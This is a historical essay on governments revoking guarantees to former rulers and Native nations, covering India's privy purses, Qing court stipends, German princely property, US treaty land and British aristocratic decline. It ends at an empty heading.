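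The constitution of 1950 protected the payments, but parliament could amend it by a two-thirds vote in each house. Article 291 charged the payments to the central treasury without an annual vote in parliament and exempted them from income tax. Article 362 required governments to respect the princes' privileges, but Article 363 barred the courts from hearing disputes about the original agreements.

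Patel told the assembly drafting the constitution that nothing had compelled the princes to give up their states, and that failing to pay them would be "a breach of faith". He exaggerated their freedom, since Indian troops had occupied Hyderabad, the richest state, a year earlier, and popular movements were demanding democracy in many others. Still, the princes could have caused serious trouble. A. P. Jain, a member of the upper house, recalled in a speech in the Rajya Sabha's *The Constitution (Twenty-Sixth Amendment) Bill, 1971* (1971) that some had tried to sabotage the scheme, one had declared independence and others had negotiated with Pakistan's founder, Jinnah. He thought the promises had been wise when India made them but had since become irrelevant.

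### A defeat by one vote

The ruling Congress party resolved to end the purses in 1967, after an election in which it lost many seats and several princes backed its opponents. By 1970 the purses cost only about 0.15 percent of the government's current spending, so saving money is very unlikely to have been the main motive. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi was moving her party to the left, and princes living on public money were easy to attack politically.

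Y. B. Chavan, the minister who handled the talks with the princes, described them in the lower house debate recorded in the Lok Sabha's *Constitution (Twenty-Fourth Amendment) Bill* (1970). He had met the princes' representatives five times since November 1967 and offered them a transitional allowance, which he refused to call compensation because he did not accept that the purses were property. The princes wanted the government to reconsider the whole idea. When they asked to see his scheme, he would not show it to them until they agreed to discuss it. Chavan also said that the Maharaja of Dhrangadhra had compared a purse to a royalty on an inexhaustible gold mine. The maharaja, who was present as an elected member, protested that Chavan was misrepresenting him.

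Gandhi's party had split in 1969 and held only 221 of the 523 seats in the lower house, as The Press' *Rajahs' Purses Critical Vote In India* (1970) reported. The amendment passed there on 2 September 1970 with help from communist, socialist and regional parties. Three days later the upper house voted 149 to 75 in favour, according to Asian Voice's *Breach of Faith*. The amendment needed two-thirds of the 224 votes, or 149⅓, so it failed by a third of a vote. One member, S. S. Rajendran, arrived a few seconds late and found the doors closed, The Hindu reported. If he had voted in favour, the result would have been 150 out of 225, exactly two-thirds.

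The government tried another route the same evening. The constitution defined a ruler as anyone the president recognised as such "for the time being". On the cabinet's advice, the president withdrew recognition from every prince, and the payments stopped at once. Gandhi also suspended seven members of her party for voting against the bill. All seven held purses or depended on people who did, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Defeat Annoys Mrs Gandhi*.

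The princes sued, and in December 1970 the Supreme Court ruled for them nine to two. The government had argued that a purse was a political pension, that the president had inherited the Crown's power over the princes, and that Article 363 kept the courts out. Justice Shah (1970), in *H. H. Maharajadhiraja Madhav Rao Jiwaji ... vs Union Of India*, wrote for seven judges. He held that the president could decide who was the rightful ruler of a state, for example when one died, but could not abolish rulers altogether. The princes were now citizens, so the government had only the powers over them that the constitution gave it. The duty to pay came from Article 291, so Article 363, which covered disputes about the old agreements, did not apply. Even Justice Mitter, who dissented, thought the order was unjustified, but he believed that Article 363 prevented the court from hearing the case.

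The victory lasted a year. Gandhi called an early election, made the purses one of its issues and won more than two-thirds of the seats in the lower house. Parliament first confirmed its power to amend any part of the constitution. In December 1971, during a war with Pakistan, it passed the Twenty-sixth Amendment, which abolished the purses and the princes' official status without compensation. The Government of India's *The Constitution (Twenty-Sixth Amendment) Act, 1971* (1971) described the purses as "unrelated to any current functions and social purposes".

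The election had changed some minds. The Rajya Sabha's *The Constitution (Twenty Fourth Amendment) Bill, 1970* (1970) lists T. Chengalvaroyan among the 75 opponents. Fifteen months later he was the first member to speak after Gandhi and supported abolition with great enthusiasm.

### Was India entitled to break its promise?

The princes' best argument was that they had already given up their states in return for the payments, and nobody proposed to return Mysore, for example, to its maharaja if the payments stopped. In 1968 Dahyabhai Patel, Vallabhbhai's son, argued in the upper house that a country should keep its word to its own citizens as carefully as its word to the United Nations (Rajya Sabha, *Constitution (Amdt.) Bill, 1964*, 1968). Another opponent of abolition, K. S. Malle Gowda, said in 1970 that the princes had more reason to come to terms with an all-powerful prime minister than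 when they still held their states. He was pleading for negotiation, but the princes' weak position also explains why the prime minister had so little need to negotiate.

Supporters of abolition replied that circumstances had changed, and Chengalvaroyan cited a doctrine of international law under which a treaty can lapse when the conditions behind it change fundamentally. This argument was weak because the main change was that India had become secure, which the princes' consent had helped to achieve. If that released India from paying, any promise of this kind would lapse once it had served its purpose.

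A better argument was that the taxpayers had never agreed to the payments. Karni Singh, whose father had signed the agreement as ruler of Bikaner, told the lower house that crowds had asked for a say during the negotiations and Menon had replied that only the rulers would have one. Singh wanted to show that India owed its unity to the princes. But by his account, two men could also commit millions of taxpayers, and their children, to supporting one man's descendants indefinitely.

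This is a good reason to end a hereditary payment but a poor reason to end it without compensation. Buying out all the purses in 1970 at 20 times their annual value would have cost about 960 million rupees, or roughly 3 percent of one year's current government spending. Japan had paid its samurai several times as much relative to its budget. Jain thought, perhaps rightly, that the princes would have got better terms if they had settled earlier.

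Critics also asked what the government would repudiate next, and whether its loans and pensions were safe. India kept paying its bondholders, but other owners had some reason to worry. The day before the debate on the princes, the upper house had passed another amendment, which let parliament rather than the courts decide how much the state would pay for private property it took. Unlike Japan's government, India's did not reassure other owners by strengthening their rights.

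The princes had won in 1970 because the constitution guaranteed their purses, but the state then amended the constitution. Raghunathrao, the former ruler of Kurundwad, challenged the abolition in 1972 and waited more than 20 years for a ruling. By then the Supreme Court had decided that parliament could amend the constitution but not destroy its "basic structure". His lawyers argued that the guarantees belonged to this structure because they had made a united India possible. In 1993 all five judges disagreed. They held that the constitution had kept its identity without the purses and that a court could not turn a moral obligation into a legal one. Justice Mohan accepted that the state might be cancelling "a just quid pro quo", but thought the people could choose to do this for equality.

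### What the princes kept

The abolition ended the purses but did not take the princes' private property. Some families turned palaces into hotels, including the Lake Palace in Udaipur and Umaid Bhawan in Jodhpur. A. P. Jain estimated that only 25 or 30 princes were very rich, while the others lived on small allowances. Losing the purse could therefore be much worse for a prince with little other income than for a maharaja with several palaces.

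Laws that applied to everyone also reduced the rich families' wealth. Land reforms in the 1950s ended many of their claims to rural rents, and national guidelines in 1972 limited a family's farmland to between 10 and 54 acres, depending on the land's quality. A 1976 law capped holdings of vacant urban land. The top wealth tax rate reached 8 percent a year in the early 1970s, so a large fortune that earned 5 percent shrank every year. A former ruler's main residence remained exempt. Families found ways around these laws, for example by dividing land among relatives, but they also had to sell a good deal of property.

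Heirs also divided estates. After a long dispute over the property of the Nawab of Rampur, the Supreme Court of India (2019) ruled that his private wealth should go to all his heirs under Muslim law, not to his successor alone.

Many princes did well in elections. Karni Singh sat in the lower house for 25 years. Madhavrao Scindia of Gwalior, the lead petitioner in the 1970 case, later joined Gandhi's party and ran the railways ministry. Amarinder Singh, the son of the last Maharaja of Patiala, twice became chief minister of Punjab. Their families had lost any right to govern, but these men still had famous names and loyal voters.

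### China's last emperor and the bannermen

The Manchu Qing dynasty had ruled China since 1644. By early 1912 revolutionaries held most of the south, but the dynasty still had the stronger army in the north. Its prime minister, Yuan Shikai, negotiated an abdication and arranged to become president of the new republic. Under the Articles of Favourable Treatment of February 1912, the six-year-old emperor, Puyi, kept his title and his private property. The republic promised him 4 million taels of silver a year, later 4 million silver dollars, and let him stay in the Forbidden City until he moved to the Summer Palace.

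The republic soon fell behind on the payments, and the court sold and pawned treasures to support itself. The government was desperately short of money and in 1913 borrowed £25 million from foreign banks, which obtained partial control over the salt tax as security. Unlike Puyi, the banks could collect from a weak government because they helped to control its revenue.

In July 1917 a general put Puyi back on the throne for 12 days. The republic left the articles in force afterwards, but its politicians could now argue that the court had broken them first. In November 1924 another general, Feng Yuxiang, who had just seized Beijing, sent soldiers to the palace and gave Puyi a few hours to leave. A revised agreement abolished his title and cut his allowance by seven-eighths, to 500,000 dollars, which he seems never to have received. The liberal scholar Hu Shi, though not a monarchist, protested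 that the republic should have negotiated the change instead of forcing it.

The dynasty's hereditary soldiers, the bannermen, received a much weaker promise. They were mostly Manchus, with some Mongols and Han Chinese. The dynasty had paid their ancestors in silver and grain to garrison its cities, and had kept them out of farming and trade. Paid posts did not keep up with the number of families, so each soldier's pay had to feed more people. In the nineteenth century, newer armies took over most of the fighting. A 1907 order to disband the provincial garrisons within ten years and give the men land had achieved little when the revolution came.

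In 1912 the republic promised to continue the bannermen's stipends until it had found them another livelihood, but it set no deadline and never found them other work. Most provincial garrisons soon lost their pay, and in Beijing the stipends dwindled and then stopped around 1924. Unlike poor samurai, the bannermen had received no bonds they could sell. Families sold their furniture and sometimes their houses. Many men pulled rickshaws or joined the police, and others hid their Manchu origins to find work.

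The bannermen might have been better off if the dynasty had bought them out decades earlier. The court kept treating them as a reserve of loyal soldiers long after they had stopped being effective, and their loyalty to the dynasty was of no use to the republic.

### Germany's referendum of 1926

More than 20 German monarchs and princes lost their thrones in November 1918. The revolutionaries left the individual states to decide who owned the forests, palaces and art that each family had held partly as rulers and partly as private owners. Some states reached settlements quickly, while others spent years in court, where judges appointed under the monarchy often sided with the families.

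In 1926 the Communists proposed to expropriate all the former ruling houses without compensation. The Social Democrats joined them, and 12.5 million people signed the petition for a referendum. Inflation had wiped out many people's savings in 1923, and they were angry that the princes were now demanding full value for their claims.

On 20 June about 14.5 million people voted for expropriation and 0.6 million against, so 96 percent of valid votes were in favour. But the government treated the proposal as a change to the constitution, which needed the support of half of all registered voters. Nearly 40 million people were registered, so the proposal fell about 5.4 million votes short. Opponents had told people to stay at home, and turnout was 39 percent, so the proposal would have failed even as an ordinary law, which required half the electorate to vote.

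This makes it hard to tell how many voters wanted to protect the princes, since some people never vote. Support for expropriation was certainly broad. The yes side won almost 4 million more votes than the Communists and Social Democrats together had received in the last national election. The princes' defenders, who included the churches and President Hindenburg, warned farmers that their own land could be expropriated next.

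Prussia settled with its former royal family, the Hohenzollerns, a few months later. The family and its branches kept about 96,000 hectares, roughly three-fifths of the disputed land, and received 15 million marks. Prussia took the rest of the land and most of the palaces. Bavaria had already put assets into a fund for its former royal family, the Wittelsbachs, in 1923, and the fund still pays them millions of euros a year.

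The Hohenzollerns lost their estates in the east after 1945, when the Soviet occupation authorities confiscated all farms over 100 hectares without compensation. After reunification, Germany refused to reverse these seizures. A 1994 law allowed limited compensation and the return of movable property, except to families whose head had substantially supported the Nazis. Historians argued for years over whether the former crown prince had done so. In 2023 the family dropped its main lawsuits, and in May 2025 it reached an agreement with the federal government, Berlin and Brandenburg. Most of the roughly 27,000 disputed objects will stay in public museums under a new foundation, and the family will get some back.

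### What the German houses had

The German princes had no more function in 1926 than the Indian princes had in 1971, and they were probably less popular than the maharajas who kept winning elections. Their main advantage was that they held forests and houses, which somebody would have had to take from them, while the Indian princes and Puyi depended on payments from a treasury. The Indian case supports this explanation, since the state that cancelled the princes' privy purses let them keep their palaces. The Wittelsbach fund also pays a former dynasty every year, but from its own assets, so no parliament has to budget for it.

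The voting rules also helped the former rulers. The German proposal would have passed easily under a rule that counted only the votes cast, as India's two-thirds rule did, unless many more of its opponents had turned out. India's rule gave its princes only 15 extra months, because Gandhi could call an election and win a larger majority. The German left had no such majority in parliament and could not easily get one.

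The German princes also had allies among farmers and churches, who had no special love for princes but could see expropriation as a threat to their own land. Guive's argument about Alaska applies here. In India, Indira Gandhi presented the privy purses as a relic of feudalism, unlike anything an ordinary person owned, and most voters had little property to worry about.

These advantages did not protect the Hohenzollerns' property east of the Elbe from the Soviet occupation. The family had the same kind of legal title as princely families in the west and had won the same referendum, but the Soviet authorities did not need the support of a majority of German voters, and no German court could stop them.

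## Land treaties with Native American nations

Between the 1770s and the 1860s the United States ratified more than 370 treaties with Native American nations, many of which guaranteed land permanently. Unlike a leisured class, the members of these nations hunted, farmed and traded for a living, and most were poor by the end of the nineteenth century. But they held valuable land under promises from the United States, which had once needed them as allies, trading partners or at least peaceful neighbours. When it stopped needing them, they had even less protection than the princes of India, who could sue, because Native nations had no general right to bring treaty claims against the United States until 1946.

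In the 1790s the US government had good reasons to honour its treaties with Native nations. It had little money and a tiny army, and it feared that Britain or Spain would arm its enemies. Jefferson, then secretary of state, wrote in 1792 that he would rather send troops against settlers who encroached on Native land than fight the war they would cause. He thought this would be fairer and cheaper. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's Encyclopedia of the Great Plains describes early treaties as a practical option for colonisers who could not win by force. After the War of 1812, settlers outnumbered Native people, and land became "a buyer's market".

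### How the terms hardened

The political scientist Arthur Spirling measured this change in *U.S. treaty making with American Indians* (2012). He digitised almost 600 treaties and similar agreements from 1784 to 1911, including some that never took effect. He then used a program to compare their wording and a statistical technique to find the single scale that best captured the differences. Treaties at one end used conciliatory language, while those at the other demanded land and resources, so he interpreted the scale as running from mild to harsh.

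Spirling (2014), in *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, reports that treaty terms worsened for Native nations in the 1820s, as the United States grew stronger and the nations weaker. Spirling found little change in terms in 1871, when Congress stopped presidents from making treaties with Native nations, although historians often treat that year as a turning point. *Reservations and Federal Power* attributes the end of treaty-making largely to the federal government's growing strength.

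The scale measures the terms of treaties, not how many acres changed hands or whether the government kept its promises. Cotton also boomed in the 1820s, so greater demand for land could explain some of the change. Demand clearly mattered in Michigan, where officials urged Native communities to move west in the late 1830s. Most refused, and only 651 of about 8,000 went. They were probably able to stay because fewer settlers wanted their land than wanted land in Georgia.

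### The Cherokee

In the Treaty of Holston (1791), the United States "solemnly" guaranteed the Cherokee Nation all the land it had not ceded. Cherokee warriors fought alongside Andrew Jackson's troops in 1814. With federal encouragement, many Cherokees set up farms, mills and ferries, and a few ran plantations with enslaved workers. By 1828 the nation had a written constitution, courts and a bilingual newspaper.

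The government had also made a conflicting promise. In 1802, when Jefferson was president, Georgia gave up its claims to land further west, and in return the government agreed to buy out Native land rights in Georgia as soon as it could do so peaceably and on reasonable terms. The Cherokees did not want to sell. Georgia began applying its own laws to their territory, and prospectors poured in after the discovery of gold. In May 1830 Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, which funded the exchange of eastern land for land beyond the Mississippi. The House vote was 102 to 97.

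In 1831 the Supreme Court refused to hear the Cherokees' case because they were a "domestic dependent nation" and not a foreign state. The next year it decided *Worcester v. Georgia*, brought by a missionary whom Georgia had sentenced to four years' hard labour for living in Cherokee country without a state licence. Chief Justice Marshall ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee country. Georgia still kept the missionary in prison until January 1833 and distributed Cherokee land to white residents by lottery, and President Jackson had no wish to stop it.

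In December 1835 federal negotiators signed the Treaty of New Echota with a small group of Cherokees who thought removal was inevitable but had no authority from their government. The treaty gave up about 7 million acres for $5 million and land in what is now Oklahoma. The cash came to about 70 cents an acre, when the government sold land for at least $1.25. The Senate ratified the treaty by 31 votes to 15, the narrowest possible two-thirds majority of those voting. Principal Chief John Ross later presented a protest with more than 15,000 names, almost the whole nation. In 1838 about 7,000 soldiers and militiamen rounded the Cherokees up. The usual estimate is that about 4,000 of 16,000 people died in the camps and on the journey west.

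### Was removal a costly mistake?

Guive uses this history to argue that expropriation rarely benefits those who do it. In his account, Jefferson wanted Native nations to adopt modern farming so that they would need less land and could give up the rest without harm. This policy was working well for the Cherokees until Jackson abandoned it, partly out of racism and partly because he lacked the police to keep whites off Cherokee land. Other Native nations then had less reason to trust American offers, and the wars became costlier.

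Jackson's policy departed less from earlier policy than this suggests. Jefferson had made the promise to Georgia. In 1803 he wrote privately to William Henry Harrison, the governor of Indiana Territory, that he would be glad to see influential Native people run up debts at government trading posts, because they would then cede land to pay the debts. Jefferson expected the eastern nations either to become American citizens or to move beyond the Mississippi. Spirling's dates are also evidence against Guive's argument, since terms hardened largely before Jackson took office in 1829. Jackson went further than Jefferson by forcing out farming nations that had done much of what the government asked.

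Policing was already weak in George Washington's time. *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights* describes how Washington, fearing a war, ordered an army general to deal with settlers on Native land, but the intrusions continued. By 1838 the government could raise 7,000 men to remove the Cherokees, so it had some means of protecting them. But protecting them would have meant confronting Georgia's militia and voters, who were happy to help with removal.

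Guive is right that removal was expensive. The Second Seminole War, which the army fought in Florida from 1835 to 1842 to force the Seminoles west, cost at least $30 million, and about 1,500 American soldiers died in it. But the government also sold the land it took. The historian Claudio Saunt estimates that it spent about $75 million on removal and received nearly $80 million from land sales. The treasury roughly broke even on these figures, and many of the planters and speculators who bought the land profited. The government may still have lost overall if distrust prolonged later wars, but gold and railways would probably have caused many of those wars anyway.

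Removal frightened other Native nations, as Guive's theory predicts, but they could do little to punish the government for it. The owners whose confidence mattered most to the American economy were white, and many of them wanted the land. Filan, in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, suggests that other Americans respect Alaskans' property partly because they are in much the same position as Alaskans. White landowners had no such reason to identify with the Cherokees, since American law treated the two groups differently.

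Guive's most plausible example of a total expropriation that benefited the people who carried it out is Tasmania, where British settlers took the whole island in the early nineteenth century. The British did negotiate there, although Guive argues that they could not because the Aboriginal people had no authorities to negotiate with. Aboriginal Tasmanians killed more than 200 colonists in several years of war. In 1830 the governor sent about 2,000 men across the settled districts in a line, at great expense, and they captured two people. He also employed George Augustus Robinson, a lay preacher, who over the next few years persuaded most of the surviving Aboriginal people to move, many of them to Flinders Island.

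In 1846 Aboriginal Tasmanians living on Flinders Island petitioned Queen Victoria. They said that they were not prisoners but had given up their country under an agreement with the governor, and that they had kept the agreement but the government had not. About 200 people had gone to the island, and by 1847 only 47 remained there, mainly because of disease. Thousands of their descendants live in Tasmania today, although Guive writes that the Tasmanians died out. The case resembles the American ones more than he acknowledges, because the colonial government made promises while fighting was expensive and could break them once the Tasmanians were on a small island and no longer a threat.

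### The Black Hills

The Lakota, or western Sioux, won the Fort Laramie Treaty of 1868 by fighting a war with the army in 1866 and 1867. The treaty reserved most of what is now western South Dakota, including the Black Hills, for their "absolute and undisturbed use and occupation". Nobody could cede any of this land unless three-quarters of the adult men signed. In a 1980 ruling, the U.S. Supreme Court described how the government broke the treaty.

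In 1874 an army expedition under George Custer confirmed gold in the Black Hills. A government commission offered the Lakota $6 million to buy the hills or $400,000 a year to rent them. Lakota leaders refused to sell for less than $70 million. In November 1875 President Grant secretly decided that the army would no longer keep miners out. Officials then ordered Lakota who were hunting outside the reservation, as the treaty allowed, to return by the end of January. The winter made this impossible, and the army went to war against those who had not returned.

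The Lakota and their allies defeated Custer at the Little Bighorn in June 1876. But the army forced many groups to surrender and took their weapons and horses, which left them dependent on government food. The treaty had guaranteed rations only until 1872, although Congress had kept paying for them. In August 1876 Congress refused to pay for more unless the Lakota gave up the Black Hills. Negotiators brought a new treaty they had already written, and only about 10 percent of the adult men signed it. Congress passed it into law anyway in February 1877.

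The treaty lasted less than nine years. The government began to break it while the Lakota could still destroy a large part of a cavalry regiment, so the end of their military threat cannot fully explain its decision. Gold had also made the land much more valuable to the people who wanted it.

Congress did not let the Lakota sue until 1920. They filed their claim in 1923, lost in 1942 and lost again before a special claims commission in 1954. A court later let them reopen the case because their former lawyer had handled it badly, and they won in 1980, when the Supreme Court upheld the U.S. Court of Claims' judgment in *Sioux Nation of Indians* (1979). That judgment awarded $17.1 million for the land, based on its value in 1877, and $450,000 for gold that prospectors had taken before the seizure. The award for the land was nearly three times the government's offer in 1875 but a quarter of what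 the Lakota had asked for.

The court also added simple interest of 5 percent a year on the value of the land. By June 1980 this came to

17.1 × 0.05 × 103.3 = $88 million,

for a total of about $106 million. If the Lakota had received the $17.1 million in 1877 and reinvested the interest at the same rate, they would have had about $2.6 billion. The method of calculating interest therefore made far more difference than the dispute over the price.

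The Lakota have never accepted the money, because they want the land and do not want to approve the sale after the fact. The Interior Department holds the award in trust and keeps the balance confidential. Nauman (2025), in *Black Hills still not for sale, Oglala Sioux Tribe rejects FOIA request*, reports speculation that the interest alone is worth over $1 billion, while Weaver, in *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians*, puts the fund at more than $2 billion. Either is possible, since the fund held $106 million in 1980 and would have had to grow about 5 percent a year to reach $1 billion by 2025, or nearly 7 percent to reach $2 billion. The higher figure would be more than a quarter of the $7.2 billion in all tribal trust accounts reported in the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Management of Tribal Trust Funds* (2026). Divided among the more than 100,000 members of the tribes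 involved, $2 billion would come to less than $20,000 each.

### Lone Wolf and allotment

In the 1880s many reformers thought Native Americans would be better off as individual landowners. The General Allotment Act of 1887 allowed the government to divide reservations into family and individual parcels, generally of 40 to 160 acres. The government would hold each parcel in trust for 25 years and then give the owner full title, and it could buy the remaining "surplus" land and open it to settlers.

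The 1867 treaty with the Kiowas, Comanches and Plains Apaches had the same three-quarters rule as the Lakota treaty. In 1892 government negotiators collected 456 signatures for allotment and the sale of the surplus land. The government's agent certified a count of 562 adult men, which meant that 81 percent had signed. Payment records later showed 639 men aged 21 or over, so the true share was about 71 percent. The tribes also complained that interpreters had promised them $2.50 an acre. The agreement paid $2 million for about 2.15 million acres of usable surplus land, or 93 cents an acre. In 1900 Congress approved an amended version by attaching it to a bill about a reservation in Idaho.

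Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued to stop the sale. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that Congress could break treaties with Native nations and that courts had to presume it had acted in good faith, so the missing signatures and alleged fraud were matters for Congress. Justice White, writing for the Court, called the sale "a mere change in the form of investment". It was a commutation in which the government, as buyer, set the price while also acting as the seller's legal guardian. In the 1980 Black Hills judgment, the Court declined to apply the presumption of good faith to a claim for compensation but left Congress's power to break treaties intact.

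Kiowa landholdings fell by more than 90 percent between 1887 and 1934, according to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (2025). The Kiowa, Comanche and Apache tribes won another $2 million in 1955 for land that the government had taken illegally. Nationwide, Native land fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended allotment. Tribal trust land now covers about 56 million acres.

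Roughly 60 million acres were lost as surplus. Most of the rest, about 27 million acres, had belonged to individual owners. Once an owner had full title, the county could tax the land and a lender could take it for an unpaid debt. Many owners had little cash, so they sold cheaply or lost the land for unpaid taxes. From 1906, officials could end the trust period early for owners they considered competent, and they sometimes did so against the owner's wishes.

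These families' losses complicate Guive's view that sharing a legal system with others protects an owner. They lost land because they had moved from treaty protection to ordinary title, with taxes and debts they often could not pay. Trust land was harder to lose, but it was also harder to use because owners needed federal approval to sell or lease it, and after several generations a single parcel could have hundreds of owners.

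### The Osage

The Osage of Oklahoma came closest to living off capital. When Congress divided their reservation in 1906, the tribe kept the oil and gas under it as common property. Each of the 2,229 people on the tribal roll received a headright, an equal share of the income. Companies paid for the right to drill and did the work. In 1925 a headright paid about $13,000, about nine times what an average American worker earned, and a family could own several.

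Many Osage could not control this money. Officials usually classed people with at least half Osage ancestry as not competent to manage their own affairs. A 1921 law generally limited adults in this group to $1,000 of their income every three months. County courts appointed guardians, often local white businessmen or lawyers, to supervise their spending. Someone with a single headright might therefore receive $4,000 of the $13,000 due in 1925 and need a guardian's permission to buy a car.

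Guardians charged large fees, sent their wards to shops that overcharged them, or stole from them. In *Killers of the Flower Moon* (2017), the journalist David Grann reports a government estimate that guardians had stolen at least $8 million by 1925. Other people murdered Osage owners to inherit their headrights. William Hale, a wealthy rancher, arranged the killing of several relatives of his nephew's Osage wife so that their headrights would pass to her and eventually to his family. Officials counted at least 24 murders in the early 1920s, and Grann thinks there were many more. In 1925 Congress barred non-Osage people from inheriting headrights from owners with at least half Osage ancestry.

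The Osage kept legal title to their oil but lost the income to people the law had put in charge of it. The local officials who should have protected the Osage were often friends or business partners of the thieves. In 2011 the federal government paid the tribe $380 million to settle claims that it too had mismanaged Osage money and oil.

### What the courts have restored

The federal government also collected rents and royalties for the owners of individual allotments, and its records were so poor that it could not show how much it owed them. In 1996 Elouise Cobell, a Blackfeet banker, led a lawsuit on behalf of about 300,000 account holders. They claimed tens of billions of dollars, and in 2010 Congress approved a $3.4 billion settlement. About $1.5 billion was for the account holders, and most of the rest was for buying small shares in divided allotments and transferring them to tribes.

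Similar disputes continue. In February 2026 the Interior Department asked a court to dismiss a suit by tribes seeking to learn how much of their money went into the estimated $23 billion spent on Native boarding schools, according to *Feds Look To Nix Tribes' $23B Boarding School Dispute* (Owens, 2026). Another suit alleges that more than 10,000 Native landowners in Oklahoma may be owed oil and gas revenue, according to a report listed in the National Indian Law Library's *2026 Trust Fund Matters News Stories* (2026).

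In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), the Supreme Court upheld a treaty promise that many people thought had lapsed a century earlier. Jimcy McGirt argued that Oklahoma could not prosecute him because he was Native American and his crime had taken place on the Muscogee (Creek) reservation. The state replied that the reservation no longer existed. The court ruled for McGirt by five votes to four because Congress had never clearly abolished it. Oklahoma courts applied the same reasoning to the Cherokees and several other nations, so most of the eastern half of the state was again recognized as reservation land.

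The *McGirt* ruling decided which government could prosecute certain crimes, and no homeowner in Tulsa lost a house as a result. In 2022, with a new member, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that Oklahoma could also prosecute non-Native people for crimes against Native victims on reservations. In 2025, Oklahoma's supreme court refused to extend *McGirt* to state income tax.

Native nations have recovered land more often when the government still owned it. In 1970 Congress returned 48,000 acres of national forest around Blue Lake in New Mexico to Taos Pueblo, much as Louis XVIII had returned the émigrés' unsold estates. Much of the Black Hills is also national forest. In 1985 Senator Bill Bradley proposed returning about 1.3 million acres of federal land there to the Sioux without taking any from private owners. South Dakota's politicians opposed the bill, and it never came to a vote.

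## Britain's landed aristocracy and its slow relative decline

Britain's landed aristocracy lost most of its political power and much of its share of national wealth between the 1870s and the 1970s, although no government in Great Britain confiscated its estates. Rents fell, other industries grew faster than farming, and Parliament taxed large fortunes more heavily. In Ireland, then part of the United Kingdom, the state bought the landlords out.

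In the early 1870s these landowners still ran the counties as unpaid magistrates, filled much of the Commons as well as the Lords, and paid for drains and barns on their tenants' farms. They lost much of this role within a generation. In 1871 the government used a royal warrant to end the sale of army commissions, after the Lords had obstructed its bill. Parliament gave many farm workers the vote in 1884 and handed county government to elected councils in 1888.

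### Who owned the land in 1873

Critics of the landlords liked to quote the census of 1861, in which only 30,766 people described themselves as landed proprietors. According to Hyder's *The Case for Land Nationalisation*, Lord Derby thought the true number was about ten times higher and called for an official count. The resulting return listed more than 920,000 landholders in England alone, about three times Derby's estimate.

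The acreages helped his opponents more. John Bateman, an Essex landowner, corrected the return and sorted the owners by size. Of about 973,000 owners in England and Wales, 703,000 had less than an acre. 400 peers owned 5.7 million acres, 1,288 large landowners without peerages owned 8.5 million, and 2,529 squires with 1,000 to 3,000 acres owned 4.3 million. Together, these 4,217 owners had 54 percent of the land in Bateman's table. The economic historian Eric Jones notes that estates of over 10,000 acres alone covered a quarter of England.

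### Rents and fixed charges

Railways and steamships then brought cheap American wheat to Britain. English wheat sold for nearly 57 shillings a quarter (eight bushels) in 1877 and less than 23 shillings in 1894. France and Germany protected their farmers with tariffs, but British voters wanted cheap bread, and landowners in Parliament could not bring back the grain duties abolished in 1846. By the mid-1890s farm rents had fallen by about a quarter on average. They fell by around two-fifths in the wheat-growing south-east but much less in the dairy country of the north-west.

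Falling rents did the most harm to owners who had large fixed payments to make. Most large estates were under family settlements, which gave the current owner the income for life but required him to support his father's widow and his own brothers and sisters. Many estates were also mortgaged, and neither the mortgage payments nor the family payments fell when rents did.

Take an estate with rents of £9,000 a year. The owner pays £2,400 in interest on a mortgage of £60,000, £1,000 to his mother and £600 to his siblings, so he has £5,000 left. If rents fall by a third, he has

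6,000 − 4,000 = £2,000,

and his own income is down by 60 percent. A neighbour with the same rents and no charges loses only a third. Retail prices also fell by about a fifth in these years, so the neighbour's £6,000 bought as much as £7,500 had before. The indebted owner's £2,000 bought only what £2,500 had bought.

Both men also had to pay taxes, tithes and repair bills. MK Heritage describes a Northamptonshire estate sale of 1919 in which one lot of 249 acres brought in about £260 a year in rent. Tithe and land tax took £67 of that, about a quarter, before any repairs.

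Good management could make things worse if the owner had borrowed to pay for it. Johnny Arkwright of Hampton Court in Herefordshire, a descendant of the cotton-spinning pioneer, sat on the council of the Royal Agricultural Society and invested heavily in his tenants' farms. *Decline and Fall* (Beale 2007) describes how Arkwright lost his tenants, his income and finally the house.

### Death duties, the Lords and the war

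In 1894 the Liberal chancellor, William Harcourt, introduced a new estate duty, which took up to 8 percent of what a rich person left at death. Later governments raised the top rate to 80 percent. The last column of the table shows how fast an estate would have to grow each year, after the family's spending, to regain its value within 30 years of one payment.

| Year | Top rate | Yearly growth needed |
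|---|---|---|
| 1894 | 8% | 0.3% |
| 1914 | 20% | 0.7% |
| 1920 | 40% | 1.7% |
| 1941 | 65% | 3.6% |
| 1950 | 80% | 5.5% |
| 1988 | 40% | 1.7% |

A family could afford death duties at the rates of 1894 or 1914, so the duties cannot explain much of the decline before the First World War. Few could have afforded the 1950 rate, but an owner paid nothing on property he had given to his heir early enough. The tenth Duke of Devonshire gave most of his estate to his son in 1946 and needed to live five more years for the gift to escape duty. He died a few months too soon, in November 1950, and the family had to sell land and works of art and give up Hardwick Hall, one of its great houses.

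In 1909 the Liberal chancellor David Lloyd George proposed taxes on increases in land values and on undeveloped land, along with higher death duties and an extra tax on large incomes. The New Statesman (2010) traces his interest in land reform to the tenants' revolt in Ireland and the inequality of landownership in Wales. The Lords broke with custom by rejecting the budget. After two elections, the Parliament Act of 1911 removed their veto over money bills and let them delay most other bills for only two years.

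The new land taxes cost more to collect than they raised, and Parliament repealed them in 1920, when Lloyd George was prime minister. The landowners lost much more by fighting the budget than they would have by paying its taxes, because the House of Lords lost its veto and could no longer block the heavier taxes that followed.

About one in five of the peers and peers' sons who served in the First World War died in it, compared with one in eight of all who served. These deaths probably did less damage to family fortunes than people often suppose. Most of the dead were sons who had not yet inherited, so their deaths triggered no death duty on the estate. Parliament also reduced the duty when a soldier's property passed to close relatives. The high taxes that the government used to pay its war debts did more financial harm.

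### How much land changed hands after the war

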